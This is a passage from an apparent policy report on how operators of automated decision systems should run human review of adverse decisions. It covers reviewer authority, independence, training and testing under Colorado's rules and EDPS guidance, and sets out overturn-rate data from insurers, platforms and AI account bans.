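A dedicated procedure makes most sense for an operator that makes many similar decisions with serious or urgent effects. A delivery platform that suspends hundreds of couriers a month needs reviewers who can read location records and restore an account within days. A general complaints team would be slow at this and would have to relearn the system with every case. The best objection to a dedicated procedure is that it helps only people who find it and whose cases fall within its scope. A courier disputing three late payments and a suspension at once could spend a week being passed between departments.

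A complaint mechanism is the better choice for an operator with few requests, especially if an ombudsman already covers its industry. In the Australian consultation, the software company Adobe warned that mandatory internal reviews could burden small businesses. A landlord with six flats, for example, may see one disputed refusal a year, and needs only someone with the authority to reconsider the application before the flat goes to another tenant. The strongest objection is that a fair complaint process can properly reject a complaint about a wrong decision because the operator followed its rules. An ombudsman who looks mainly at conduct may not correct the decision either. This objection is much weaker if the complaint handler must also ask whether the decision itself should change, as Article 20 requires of platforms.

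Most operators that already have a complaints team and receive a steady number of review requests should combine the complaint mechanism with a separate review procedure. This gives people a familiar place to send requests and reviewers who can change the decision. The strongest objection is that the combination relies on whoever first reads each message to recognise a request for review. If that employee has two minutes per message and a target for closing cases, disputed decisions will be filed with complaints about waiting times and never reach the reviewers. An operator can check for this by having a reviewer read a sample of ordinary complaints each month and count how many were asking for a different decision.

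## What makes a reviewer able to change the decision

Even if the lender passes the applicant's request to a reviewer the same morning, the outcome depends on that reviewer. Someone who can't approve loans, has eight minutes for the file, or expects trouble for disagreeing with the model will probably confirm the refusal, even with the applicant's bank statement on the screen.

The Colorado General Assembly's act on automated decisions defines "meaningful human review" as review by a person the operator designates, who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have enough information to understand the system's output, and consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not "default to the system output". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would add several requirements.

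| What the reviewer needs | In the act | Added by the August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to approve, modify or override | No steering by upper management |
| Independence | Not mentioned | A person who neither made the decision nor works under whoever did, "whenever feasible" |
| Training | Training to conduct the review | Set topics, including accuracy and objectivity |
| Original evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | Enough subject knowledge to judge whether more evidence would help |
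| Understanding of the system | Intended use, limitations, types of input, principal factors | Training on the information the system considered |
| Time | Not mentioned | Only a deadline for the reply |
| Freedom to disagree | Not mentioned | Protection from retaliation |

The attorney general adopted a revised text on 19 November 2026, but it isn't yet final, as Staney explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a newsletter article for recruiters. The revised text keeps the August draft's review deadlines and its rule that automated technology "may not assist" the reviewer. Other parts of that draft, including the one on independence, may have changed. In a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has paused enforcement of the act until two weeks after the judge rules.

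Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the October draft is more prescriptive than the act, which Crenshaw describes as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That description leaves out much of the act's definition, which also covers the evidence, the reviewer's understanding of the output and the ban on defaulting to it. But the objection has some merit against the rule on independence, which the August draft doesn't tie to anything in the definition. The draft ties its other standards for reviewers to particular words in the act. For instance, it treats protection from retaliation as part of having meaningful authority.

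### Authority and independence

A reviewer without authority can only make recommendations, which the operator may ignore. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm.

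Reviewers can also have authority in theory but not in practice. The lender's reviewer might be allowed to approve loans only up to £3,000, when our applicant asked for £5,000. Or the lending software might block any loan to someone who scores below 600, whatever the reviewer enters. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for EU institutions, includes questions on whether the task description explicitly mentions the power to override and whether the override button is easy to reach. The button matters because a reviewer who has to email the IT department to change each result will probably change fewer of them.

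The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that what matters is whether a person has "the practical ability and authority to override" the output, not whether they routinely use it. It was discussing people who take part in the original decision, but the argument applies equally to reviewers. A reviewer who confirms fifty correct refusals in a row has done the job properly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that reviewer could have overturned any of them. Colorado's adopted rules handle this problem sensibly for original decisions. According to Staney, an operator can cite a decision that departed from the software's output to show that a person exercised independent judgment, but this is only one of several kinds of evidence it can use.

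Independence matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. An underwriter who refused an application has to admit a mistake to approve it on review. A subordinate reviewing the refusal has to point out the boss's mistake, which may be harder.

The draft rule on independence works less well when software made the decision alone, because there may be no original human decision-maker. The manager who chose the lender's threshold of 600 never saw our applicant's file, so the rule would arguably let that manager review the refusal. But this manager has more to lose from a reversal than most underwriters would. Operators should also avoid assigning reviews to anyone who chose, built or configured the system, if someone else can do them.

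The securities trade association SIFMA thinks the test of a meaningful review should be "competence and authority", not organisational separation. This objection is reasonable for a firm where only two people understand a complex product. If one of them made the decision and the other is on leave, an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the product would do more harm than good. But the draft already allows for this by requiring independence only "whenever feasible". A bank with forty underwriters could easily meet the requirement by giving the file to one who didn't make the original decision.

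SIFMA also asked Colorado to accept existing business records as documentation of a review. That seems fine if the records show what the reviewer read and why they reached the decision, which a log entry like "case closed, no change" doesn't do. SIFMA supported the draft's deadlines for replies, so securities firms, at least, appear to think 45 days is feasible.

### Training, evidence and knowledge of the system

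Untrained reviewers don't know which records to doubt. Someone new to lending might treat the agency's entry for the £340 debt as proof that the applicant owes the money, whereas an experienced underwriter would know that creditors sometimes fail to report a payment. The August draft would require more expertise for decisions with more serious consequences, so someone reviewing evictions would need to know more than someone reviewing store cards.

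The EDPS checklist recommends training on automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output when one should question it) and exercises based on real failures of the system. It also recommends that operators reconsider their oversight procedures whenever they update the system. If the lender's new model starts using rent payments, for example, a reviewer trained on the old model won't think to check whether the rent data are complete.

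The act requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence but doesn't define the term. It most naturally means the original material behind the decision, rather than a score or summary. For our applicant, this would be the bank statement and perhaps the phone company's account history. A reviewer who looked only at the credit report would just see the same unpaid debt again.

Reviewers also need to know what the system can't do, though they don't need its source code or the model's weights. Suppose a developer trained its model on people with at least three years of credit history, and the lender used it to score someone who moved to the country eight months ago. A reviewer who knows this can give the score less weight. Colorado's act requires developers to tell operators about a system's known limitations and, where applicable, to provide instructions for human review.

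The EDPS recommends showing people a confidence score, a percentage that indicates how certain the system is of its output. This could help a reviewer notice borderline cases, but it may mislead in a case like our applicant's. The model might rate the applicant a bad risk with 95% confidence because the record of the debt is unambiguous, even though the record is wrong and the model cannot detect the error. Reviewers should learn that a confidence score does not measure whether the input data are correct.

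### Time and freedom to disagree

A reviewer who works seven hours a day and spends half an hour on each file can complete at most 14 reviews a day. If the manager expects 40, each file gets about ten minutes, and the reviewer will start to rely on the score because it is the quickest thing to read. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. These measures were designed for people who supervise systems, but they suit reviewers just as well.

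In March 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator consulted on draft guidance on meaningful human intervention. It warned that an employee who is under time pressure or working with an unclear screen may have too little influence on the outcome. The draft covered technology and design, process, and governance as well as people, and a capable reviewer can still fail because of other people's choices in those areas.

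Colorado's definition of human review doesn't mention time, which is odd because the adopted rules do mention it for the original decision. Staney explains that an employer can rebut the presumption that software influenced a hiring decision with evidence that the person deciding "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent analysis. When a rejected candidate asks for a review, the reviewer needs enough time at least as much as the person who made the original decision.

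The EDPS observes that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. This fear is harder to measure than workload. In lending, a reviewer who thinks only about job security will confirm almost every refusal. If the reviewer approves our applicant and the loan defaults, the lender has a record with the reviewer's name on it. But when a refusal is wrongly confirmed, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody at the lender learns that the loan would have been repaid.

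Colorado's August draft would forbid "steering by the upper management" and require operators to shield reviewers from retaliation. The ban on steering may be too narrow, because a team leader who sets targets for closing cases isn't upper management. The draft also leaves open how an operator should treat a reviewer who makes real mistakes. A lender, for example, could judge reviewers on their reasoning and the evidence they considered, not on how a single loan turned out. It could still check whether loans approved on review default much more often than other loans, but it would need a fair number of loans approved on review for a meaningful comparison.

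The EDPS checklist recommends "stop-the-line" authority for suspected faults in the system itself, a formal power to pause the whole system without risk of reprisal. A reviewer who finds the same false phone debt in six files in one morning could then stop further refusals based on it while someone investigates. Many lenders would hesitate to let one employee halt all lending. A narrower power to suspend refusals with a particular cause would disrupt lending less, and reviewers would be more likely to use it.

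### How well do people oversee software?

People often fail to correct software even when they have the authority and expertise to do so. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category only about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was correct. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%.

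*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Some made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a generic AI system that discriminated, and others with recommendations from a system programmed to be fair.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, but their own biases still affected the outcome. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

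The sample is large and made up of people who do this kind of work, so the result is more convincing than one from students. But it was an experiment, and its decisions affected no real jobs or loans. The results also suggest that improving the system may reduce discrimination more than asking people to monitor it.

Ben Green had reached a similar conclusion from earlier evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found two main flaws. People were mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable because officials could point to the human who was supposedly in control. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight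 works, and submit both to public scrutiny.

The EDPS now takes much the same view. In its checklist, it says human oversight is no "silver bullet" and advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be used until the operator has dealt with the risks.

Reviewers who often agree with a tool are not necessarily deferring to it, because the tool may be good or they may have reached the same view alone. This weakens some of the evidence from practice. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to estimate whether suspects would reoffend, and the EDPS treats the fact that officers frequently followed it as a classic case of automation bias. The experiments are more informative because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

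### From oversight to review on request

None of this research tested reviewers who re-examine a decision at the affected person's request. There are good reasons to expect such reviewers to do better than overseers.

An overseer usually sees very few mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the overseer reads 49 correct decisions for each wrong one, which makes it hard to stay alert. People who ask for a review have generally noticed something they think is wrong. If 50 of them ask and 15 have a good case, the reviewer will find a mistake in almost a third of the files. The operator also has time to spend half an hour on each of 50 files, which it wouldn't have for 1,000.

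New evidence probably does the most to help a reviewer change a decision. The radiologists were looking at the same image as the software, so to disagree with it they had to trust their own reading over its suggestion. Our applicant's reviewer only has to notice that the model relied on a debt that no longer exists. The reviewer can do that without being, or feeling, better than the model at predicting who will repay, so deference to the model's supposed expertise should matter less.

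There are also reasons to expect reviewers to do worse than overseers. Unlike an overseer, who looks at a recommendation, a reviewer looks at a decision that the operator has already made and perhaps defended in a letter. Reversing it may mean an apology, extra work and questions about other cases. Reviewers may also discount what applicants tell them because applicants want the loan.

The findings on automation bias probably apply only weakly to requests that come with clear new evidence, but almost fully to requests that come with none. The software predicted that the Colorado tenant with a perfect record would miss rent, and the tenant can only argue that the prediction is wrong. The reviewer then has to set their own judgment against the software's, much as the radiologists did.

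The findings on discrimination are more worrying because, as Lyons and colleagues warned, reviews of individual decisions may not expose it. A woman refused a loan can't see that the system approved men with similar finances, and a reviewer who finds every fact in her file correct may confirm a discriminatory decision.

### How to test reviewers

Training and good intentions do not guarantee a careful review, so operators need to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes. The EDPS checklist suggests several ways to test people who oversee systems, and most could work for reviewers with small changes.

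| Measure in the checklist | How a lender could use it for reviews |
|---|---|
| Planted anomalies | Add invented files with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue |
| Tests without the system | Ask for a decision from the evidence alone, with the score hidden |
| Logged overrides | Record and analyse every reversal and its cause |
| Sampling of logs | Have a colleague re-examine, say, 10% of files, including confirmed refusals |
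| Two independent overseers | Give the most serious cases to two reviewers who don't see each other's conclusions |
| Rotation | Move reviewers between tasks so that they don't work on habit |

Planted cases are the clearest test of a reviewer because the lender already knows the right decision in each one. They should include some correct refusals, since otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. The number of planted cases will usually be small. If the lender plants 20 wrong refusals in a year and a reviewer catches 12, that reviewer's true success rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. That range is too wide to rank reviewers, but it would be enough to show that too many mistakes are getting through.

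Planted cases can also damage trust. Reviewers who suspect that any file may be planted might spend their time trying to spot the fakes. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't harm people's performance or affect individuals, so planted cases shouldn't delay real applications. The lender should tell reviewers that it uses planted cases and how it uses the results.

Hiding the score at first is useful in ordinary reviews as well as in tests. The reviewer could read the bank statement and the application, write down a provisional decision, and only then look at the model's output. This makes it easier to check whether the reviewer has met Colorado's requirement not to "default to the system output", which is otherwise almost impossible to verify. Hiding the score doesn't work when the dispute is about the score itself.

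The checklist also recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. The EDPS suggests this to protect privacy, but the Joint Research Centre's findings provide another reason. If reviewers are biased, a lender may get fairer decisions by hiding applicants' names and sex unless the case depends on them.

Two reviewers can catch more mistakes than one, but only if they work independently. If each misses 30% of wrong refusals and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. If the second reviewer reads the first one's conclusion, or both rely on the same misleading score, they may miss nearly as many as one reviewer would alone. The EDPS recommends a second person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and a documented way to settle disagreements. That recommendation would cover many loan refusals, but a second reviewer for every one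 would probably cost more than it is worth.

Operators should be careful with the checklist's suggestion to measure performance by how often reviewers override decisions. That figure is useful information for managers, but making it a target would push reviewers to change decisions, or leave them unchanged, for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

All these measures cost money, and small operators can't adopt most of them. Seyfarth described Colorado's August draft as making human review "a staffed, documented process", which is a burden for a small landlord. The EDPS accepts that lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach. The landlord could reasonably just read the applicant's evidence before looking at the software's result and write down the reason for the final decision.

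### Can software help the reviewer?

Colorado's rule that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" a human review does not cover all software. The act's definition of that technology excludes databases, calculators and tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A reviewer could therefore probably use software to translate a bank statement or summarise a 300-page file. However, the act refers to human review "of administrative processing", which makes the exclusion less certain, and the attorney general could usefully clarify it.

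A reviewer who asked a chatbot whether to approve the loan would be in a different position, because the chatbot would be giving a recommendation about an individual, which is what the act means by automated decision-making technology. The distinction between summarising and recommending is sensible but easily blurred. A summary that begins with the unpaid debt and mentions the bank statement on its last line is in practice a recommendation. Reviewers who use summaries should at least open the applicant's own documents.

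Banning reviewers from using a second automated system would avoid the risk that it repeats the first one's mistakes, or that reviewers again accept its output too readily. But a tired reviewer may overlook a payment on page 212 that software would find in seconds. Software that searches the file for evidence in the applicant's favour and shows the reviewer the page seems much safer than software that proposes an answer, because the reviewer can check the page directly.

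*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose accuracy when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

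The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since. If software now outperforms people at more of these tasks, adding a person could lower accuracy in more cases than it did then. This is the best argument for letting software do the whole review. A defender of automated review could add that software doesn't get tired, isn't swayed by fear of a manager and can check every application equally thoroughly.

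The argument is fairly strong for disputes about prediction, where both reviewers have the same facts. It is weaker when the case depends on something missing from the operator's records, such as a phone call to the company that once held the debt. A review can also have purposes other than accuracy. Someone refused a home may want a person to take responsibility for the refusal, and a more accurate system doesn't provide that.

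For now, where Colorado, EU or UK law gives someone a right to a human reviewer, an operator can't satisfy that right by using a second model, however good the model is.

Operators can still use a second system outside the formal review. A lender could run every refusal through a different model overnight and send the doubtful ones to a person, which would help applicants who never request a review. A mistake by the second model would do little harm, because either the person would read a file unnecessarily or the refusal would stand as before. Applicants whom the second model didn't flag would keep their right to ask for a human reviewer, and the lender shouldn't tell that reviewer that a second model had checked the refusal and not flagged it.

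## How often people ask for review, and what it changes

Most people who receive an adverse decision never ask for a review. Those who do ask win often in some settings and rarely in others. The best public figures come from health insurance, social media and an AI company.

The insurance figures below come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF. The number of TikTok removals comes from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The complaint figures come from Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of platforms' own reports. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

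| | Adverse decisions | Requests | Share reversed | Who decided first | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 4.1 million denials | About 470,000 | 80.7%, in full or part | Not separated | A physician, if medical necessity is in dispute |
| TikTok in the EU, July to December 2025 | About 112 million removals | 15.4 million complaints | 46.2%, in full or part | Software alone for 93.8% | Staff, or software that staff supervise |
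| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million banned accounts | 398,000 | 10.6% | Not stated | Not stated |

### Insurance denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. They require advance approval for many expensive treatments. In 2024 they decided 52.8 million requests for approval and denied 7.7% of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Appeals changed about 380,000 decisions, or roughly one in eleven of all denials. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

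The 80% success rate on appeal can't be assumed to apply to those 3.6 million, because doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. KFF also notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, so the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. The 80% also includes partial reversals, such as a case where an insurer approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions and added two more on appeal.

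The results vary widely between insurers. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene had also denied an above-average share of requests. Both of its rates could be high because it refuses requests quickly and reviews them properly only on appeal, or equally because doctors send it incomplete requests. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals.

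Insurers report a single total for denials, without separating those that an algorithm prompted from those that a doctor decided on alone, so none of this shows how software performed.

### Complaints to platforms, and disputes outside them

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the second half of 2025, the platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

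YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints, and the online shop Shein did so in 93.5%. A difference in the accuracy of the first decisions is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A shop may restore a product as soon as the seller sends a missing document, whereas a dispute over a video usually depends on how someone interprets a rule.

Complaints about content that a platform has left up may succeed much less often than average. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by the organisation HateAid of how platforms handle reports of illegal content. HateAid's complaints through the platforms' internal complaint systems succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

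Software makes nearly all of TikTok's first decisions. In the first half of 2026, it removed 94.1% of about 104 million items without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

The totals don't show how many of the complaints a person actually read. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If they had read every one, each moderator would have handled more than 30 per working day on top of their other work. That is possible with short videos, but it leaves far less time per complaint than the half hour our lender's reviewer could spend on a loan.

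*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit, distinguishes bots' moderation actions from people's. Among cases in which moderators' actions conflicted, 87% began with a bot's action and ended with a human's. In 93.5% of those, a person approved a post directly after a bot removed it. These figures cover only cases with conflicting actions, so they don't show how often the bots were wrong overall. Moderators can also restore a post that nobody has complained about.

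Very few users take a dispute outside the platform. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 disputes to the outside dispute bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a body can rule for the user without seeing the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the busiest of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the content and the user won by default. When the centre's staff could review the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Users won 88% of all decided disputes, including the defaults.

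Users with suspended accounts fared worst. The centre had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of the disputes where it did so.

Winning doesn't guarantee that anything changes either, since the decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok's handling of content ended up in line with the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta, so a photographer who wins against Instagram after two months will probably still not have the account back. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its work is useful, but the figures for Meta do little to show that.

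### Banned users of an AI model

Anthropic has published figures on banned accounts for four six-month periods. The older figures appear in its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the campaign site No AI Lockout repeats the figures for late 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans reversed | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
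| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled, while banned users were about as likely to appeal as before. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or become more generous on appeal, and the totals fit either explanation. The 96% of banned users who didn't appeal did not necessarily accept their bans. Some of those accounts probably belonged to spammers, who would find it easier to open a new account than to appeal.

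Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "proactive detection systems". According to the company's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, its Safeguards team can investigate why an account was disabled. Neither document shows how many bans software imposed alone or whether a person read each appeal, so the 42,000 reversals may include some that don't count as human review.

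### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applications in a year, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. One in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asks for a review, which makes 100 requests. One in fifty of the 19,000 correctly refused applicants also asks, which makes 380. The reviewers reverse 80 of the 100 wrong refusals (80%) and mistakenly reverse 19 of the 380 correct ones (5%).

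The lender would report 99 reversals from 480 requests, an overturn rate of 20.6%. The true error rate is 5%, so anyone who mistook the overturn rate for the error rate would think the model makes about four times as many mistakes as it does. Only 80 of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants, or 8%, would get redress, even though the reviewers catch most of the mistakes they see. At 45 minutes each, the reviews would take 360 hours.

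The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| What changes | Requests | Overturn rate | True error rate | Wrongly refused who get redress | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 480 | 20.6% | 5% | 8% | 360 |
| 2,000 refusals are wrong | 560 | 31.8% | 10% | 8% | 420 |
| One in five of the wrongly refused asks | 580 | 30.9% | 5% | 16% | 435 |
| One in 25 of the rightly refused asks | 860 | 13.7% | 5% | 8% | 645 |
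| Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong refusals | 480 | 12.3% | 5% | 4% | 360 |
| Reviewers reverse 10% of the right refusals | 480 | 24.6% | 5% | 8% | 360 |
| Each review takes 20 minutes | 480 | 20.6% | 5% | 8% | 160 |

The overturn rate rises to 31.8% if the model makes twice as many mistakes, and to 30.9% if the lender writes clearer refusal letters and twice as many wrongly refused applicants ask for review. A manager who saw only the overturn rate could hardly tell whether the model had got worse or the letters had improved. A manager told to lower the rate could do so by hiring reviewers who miss more mistakes.

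In this calculation, 90% of wrongly refused applicants never ask for review, so even perfect reviewers would raise the share who get redress only from 8% to 10%.

Reversals can still show the minimum number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrong decisions. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were not typical of everyone affected. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target, unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were unjustified.

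For our lender, 99 reversals out of 20,000 refusals suggest a minimum error rate of about 0.5%, or 0.4% without the 19 mistaken reversals, both far below the true 5%. The minimum can show that a system is worse than its operator promised, but a low one is not evidence that the system is good.

This method is hard to apply from outside, as TikTok's figures show. According to the trade news site Global Dating Insights, TikTok found on later checks that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. But in the same half-year, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 6.4% of its removals.

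The two figures may describe different decisions, so they may not be as incompatible as they look. Complaints can concern things other than removals, some will relate to decisions from the previous half-year, and a reviewer may restore a post because the user has added context. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a clash between reversals and an internal audit tests the measurements and is little evidence of how good the moderation is. An outsider can fairly ask TikTok to explain the difference, but can't conclude from it that the 97.6% figure is false.

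### Do people value a review for the mistakes it corrects?

People might want the option of a review even if it rarely changes anything. Early experiments on this mostly tested whether review makes a decision seem fair, and their results were mixed.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation. The experiment compared several forms of appeal, and none made people see the decisions as fairer.

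*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons et al., 2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing a refused loan. The type of review and its speed mattered more to them than who carried it out. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso found in an online study that people who want more control over their lives prefer human reviewers more strongly. They had theorised that people expect a human to be easier to influence than software. If so, people prefer human reviewers partly because they hope to persuade them, which an operator has some reason to resist.

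Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan. The story's 24 versions varied in whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, whether Kim got an explanation, and whether an employee checked the cases in which the software had low confidence. They also varied in whether Kim had no right to contest the refusal, a right to send more information to the same decision-maker, or a right to a completely new decision by a different person.

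The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that the employee's oversight did. This result bears on whether oversight can replace review, but it has limits. With about 11 people per version, the study could compare the main features far better than their combinations. The participants also judged a refusal that had happened to somebody else.

Later work found more favourable views of human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes and then surveyed 223 people about a city's system for detecting illegal rentals. Participants thought a human working with software was more able and more benevolent than software alone. These views were about a person's part in the original decision, so they don't show what people think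 of a review afterwards.

The largest of these experiments, reported in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, covers both. The researchers asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in six features, including who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that people would choose a system.

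| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
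| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued re-review almost the same at all three error rates, even when one system made three times as many mistakes as another. The differences fell within a margin that the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. If people wanted re-review only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants value such procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect.

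This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Applicants may have assumed that a company with a bad system would also have bad reviewers, which would cancel the extra value of a review. They may also have judged each feature without considering how it affected the others. Even the best system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, so the results can't show whether people would want a review of a nearly perfect system's decisions. The experiment also didn't require anyone to spend time writing an appeal.

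For employers, it still suggests that neither a more accurate model nor a bias audit will make up for the loss of a review in applicants' eyes. The job seekers valued a bias audit less than half as much as a review.

### Who doesn't ask

People say they want a right to appeal, but only about 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned in early 2026 appealed. People appeal far more readily in the laboratory. In the experiment reported in *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants competed for school places under two assignment methods and could appeal afterwards. When they had an opportunity to appeal, they took it 67% of the time under one method and 82% under the other, and their decisions depended strongly on how badly they had done.

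Those participants were playing for payoffs in a game whose rules included appeals, whereas a refused borrower may not know that a review exists. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of one's rights among the barriers to going to court over an algorithmic decision, and the last two must also keep people from asking for a free review. In Myers West's survey of platform users, 230 of the 519 respondents had appealed, though many had received no instructions on how to do so. The bodies that handle disputes outside the platforms are even less well known. Appeals Centre Europe called them Europe's "best-kept secret", according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

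Some people don't ask for review because asking carries a risk. In the second half of 2025, YouTube decided 7.0 million complaints and imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Much of this may have been spam, but someone who has already lost twice and isn't sure what "manifestly unfounded" means has a reason not to try again.

Overturn rates also don't show who benefits from review. Suppose that half of our lender's 1,000 wrongly refused applicants are used to dealing with banks, and that 18% of them ask for a review, compared with 2% of the other half. That makes 90 requests from the experienced group and 10 from the rest. If reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they review in each group, 14.4% of the experienced applicants get redress, compared with 1.6% of the others. The lender's overturn rate would still be 20.6%.

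In health insurance, whether a denial is appealed may depend as much on the doctor's office as on the patient, since doctors can appeal on their patients' behalf. Appeal rates also differ by insurer. People appealed 19.9% of CVS Health's denials and 1.6% of Kaiser's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle more disagreements before they reach an appeal, and its low rate may be less worrying than a low rate elsewhere.

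### Reviewing refusals that nobody has disputed

An operator can reach some of the people who don't ask for review by reviewing refusals without a request. This can serve two purposes, each of which calls for a different way of selecting refusals.

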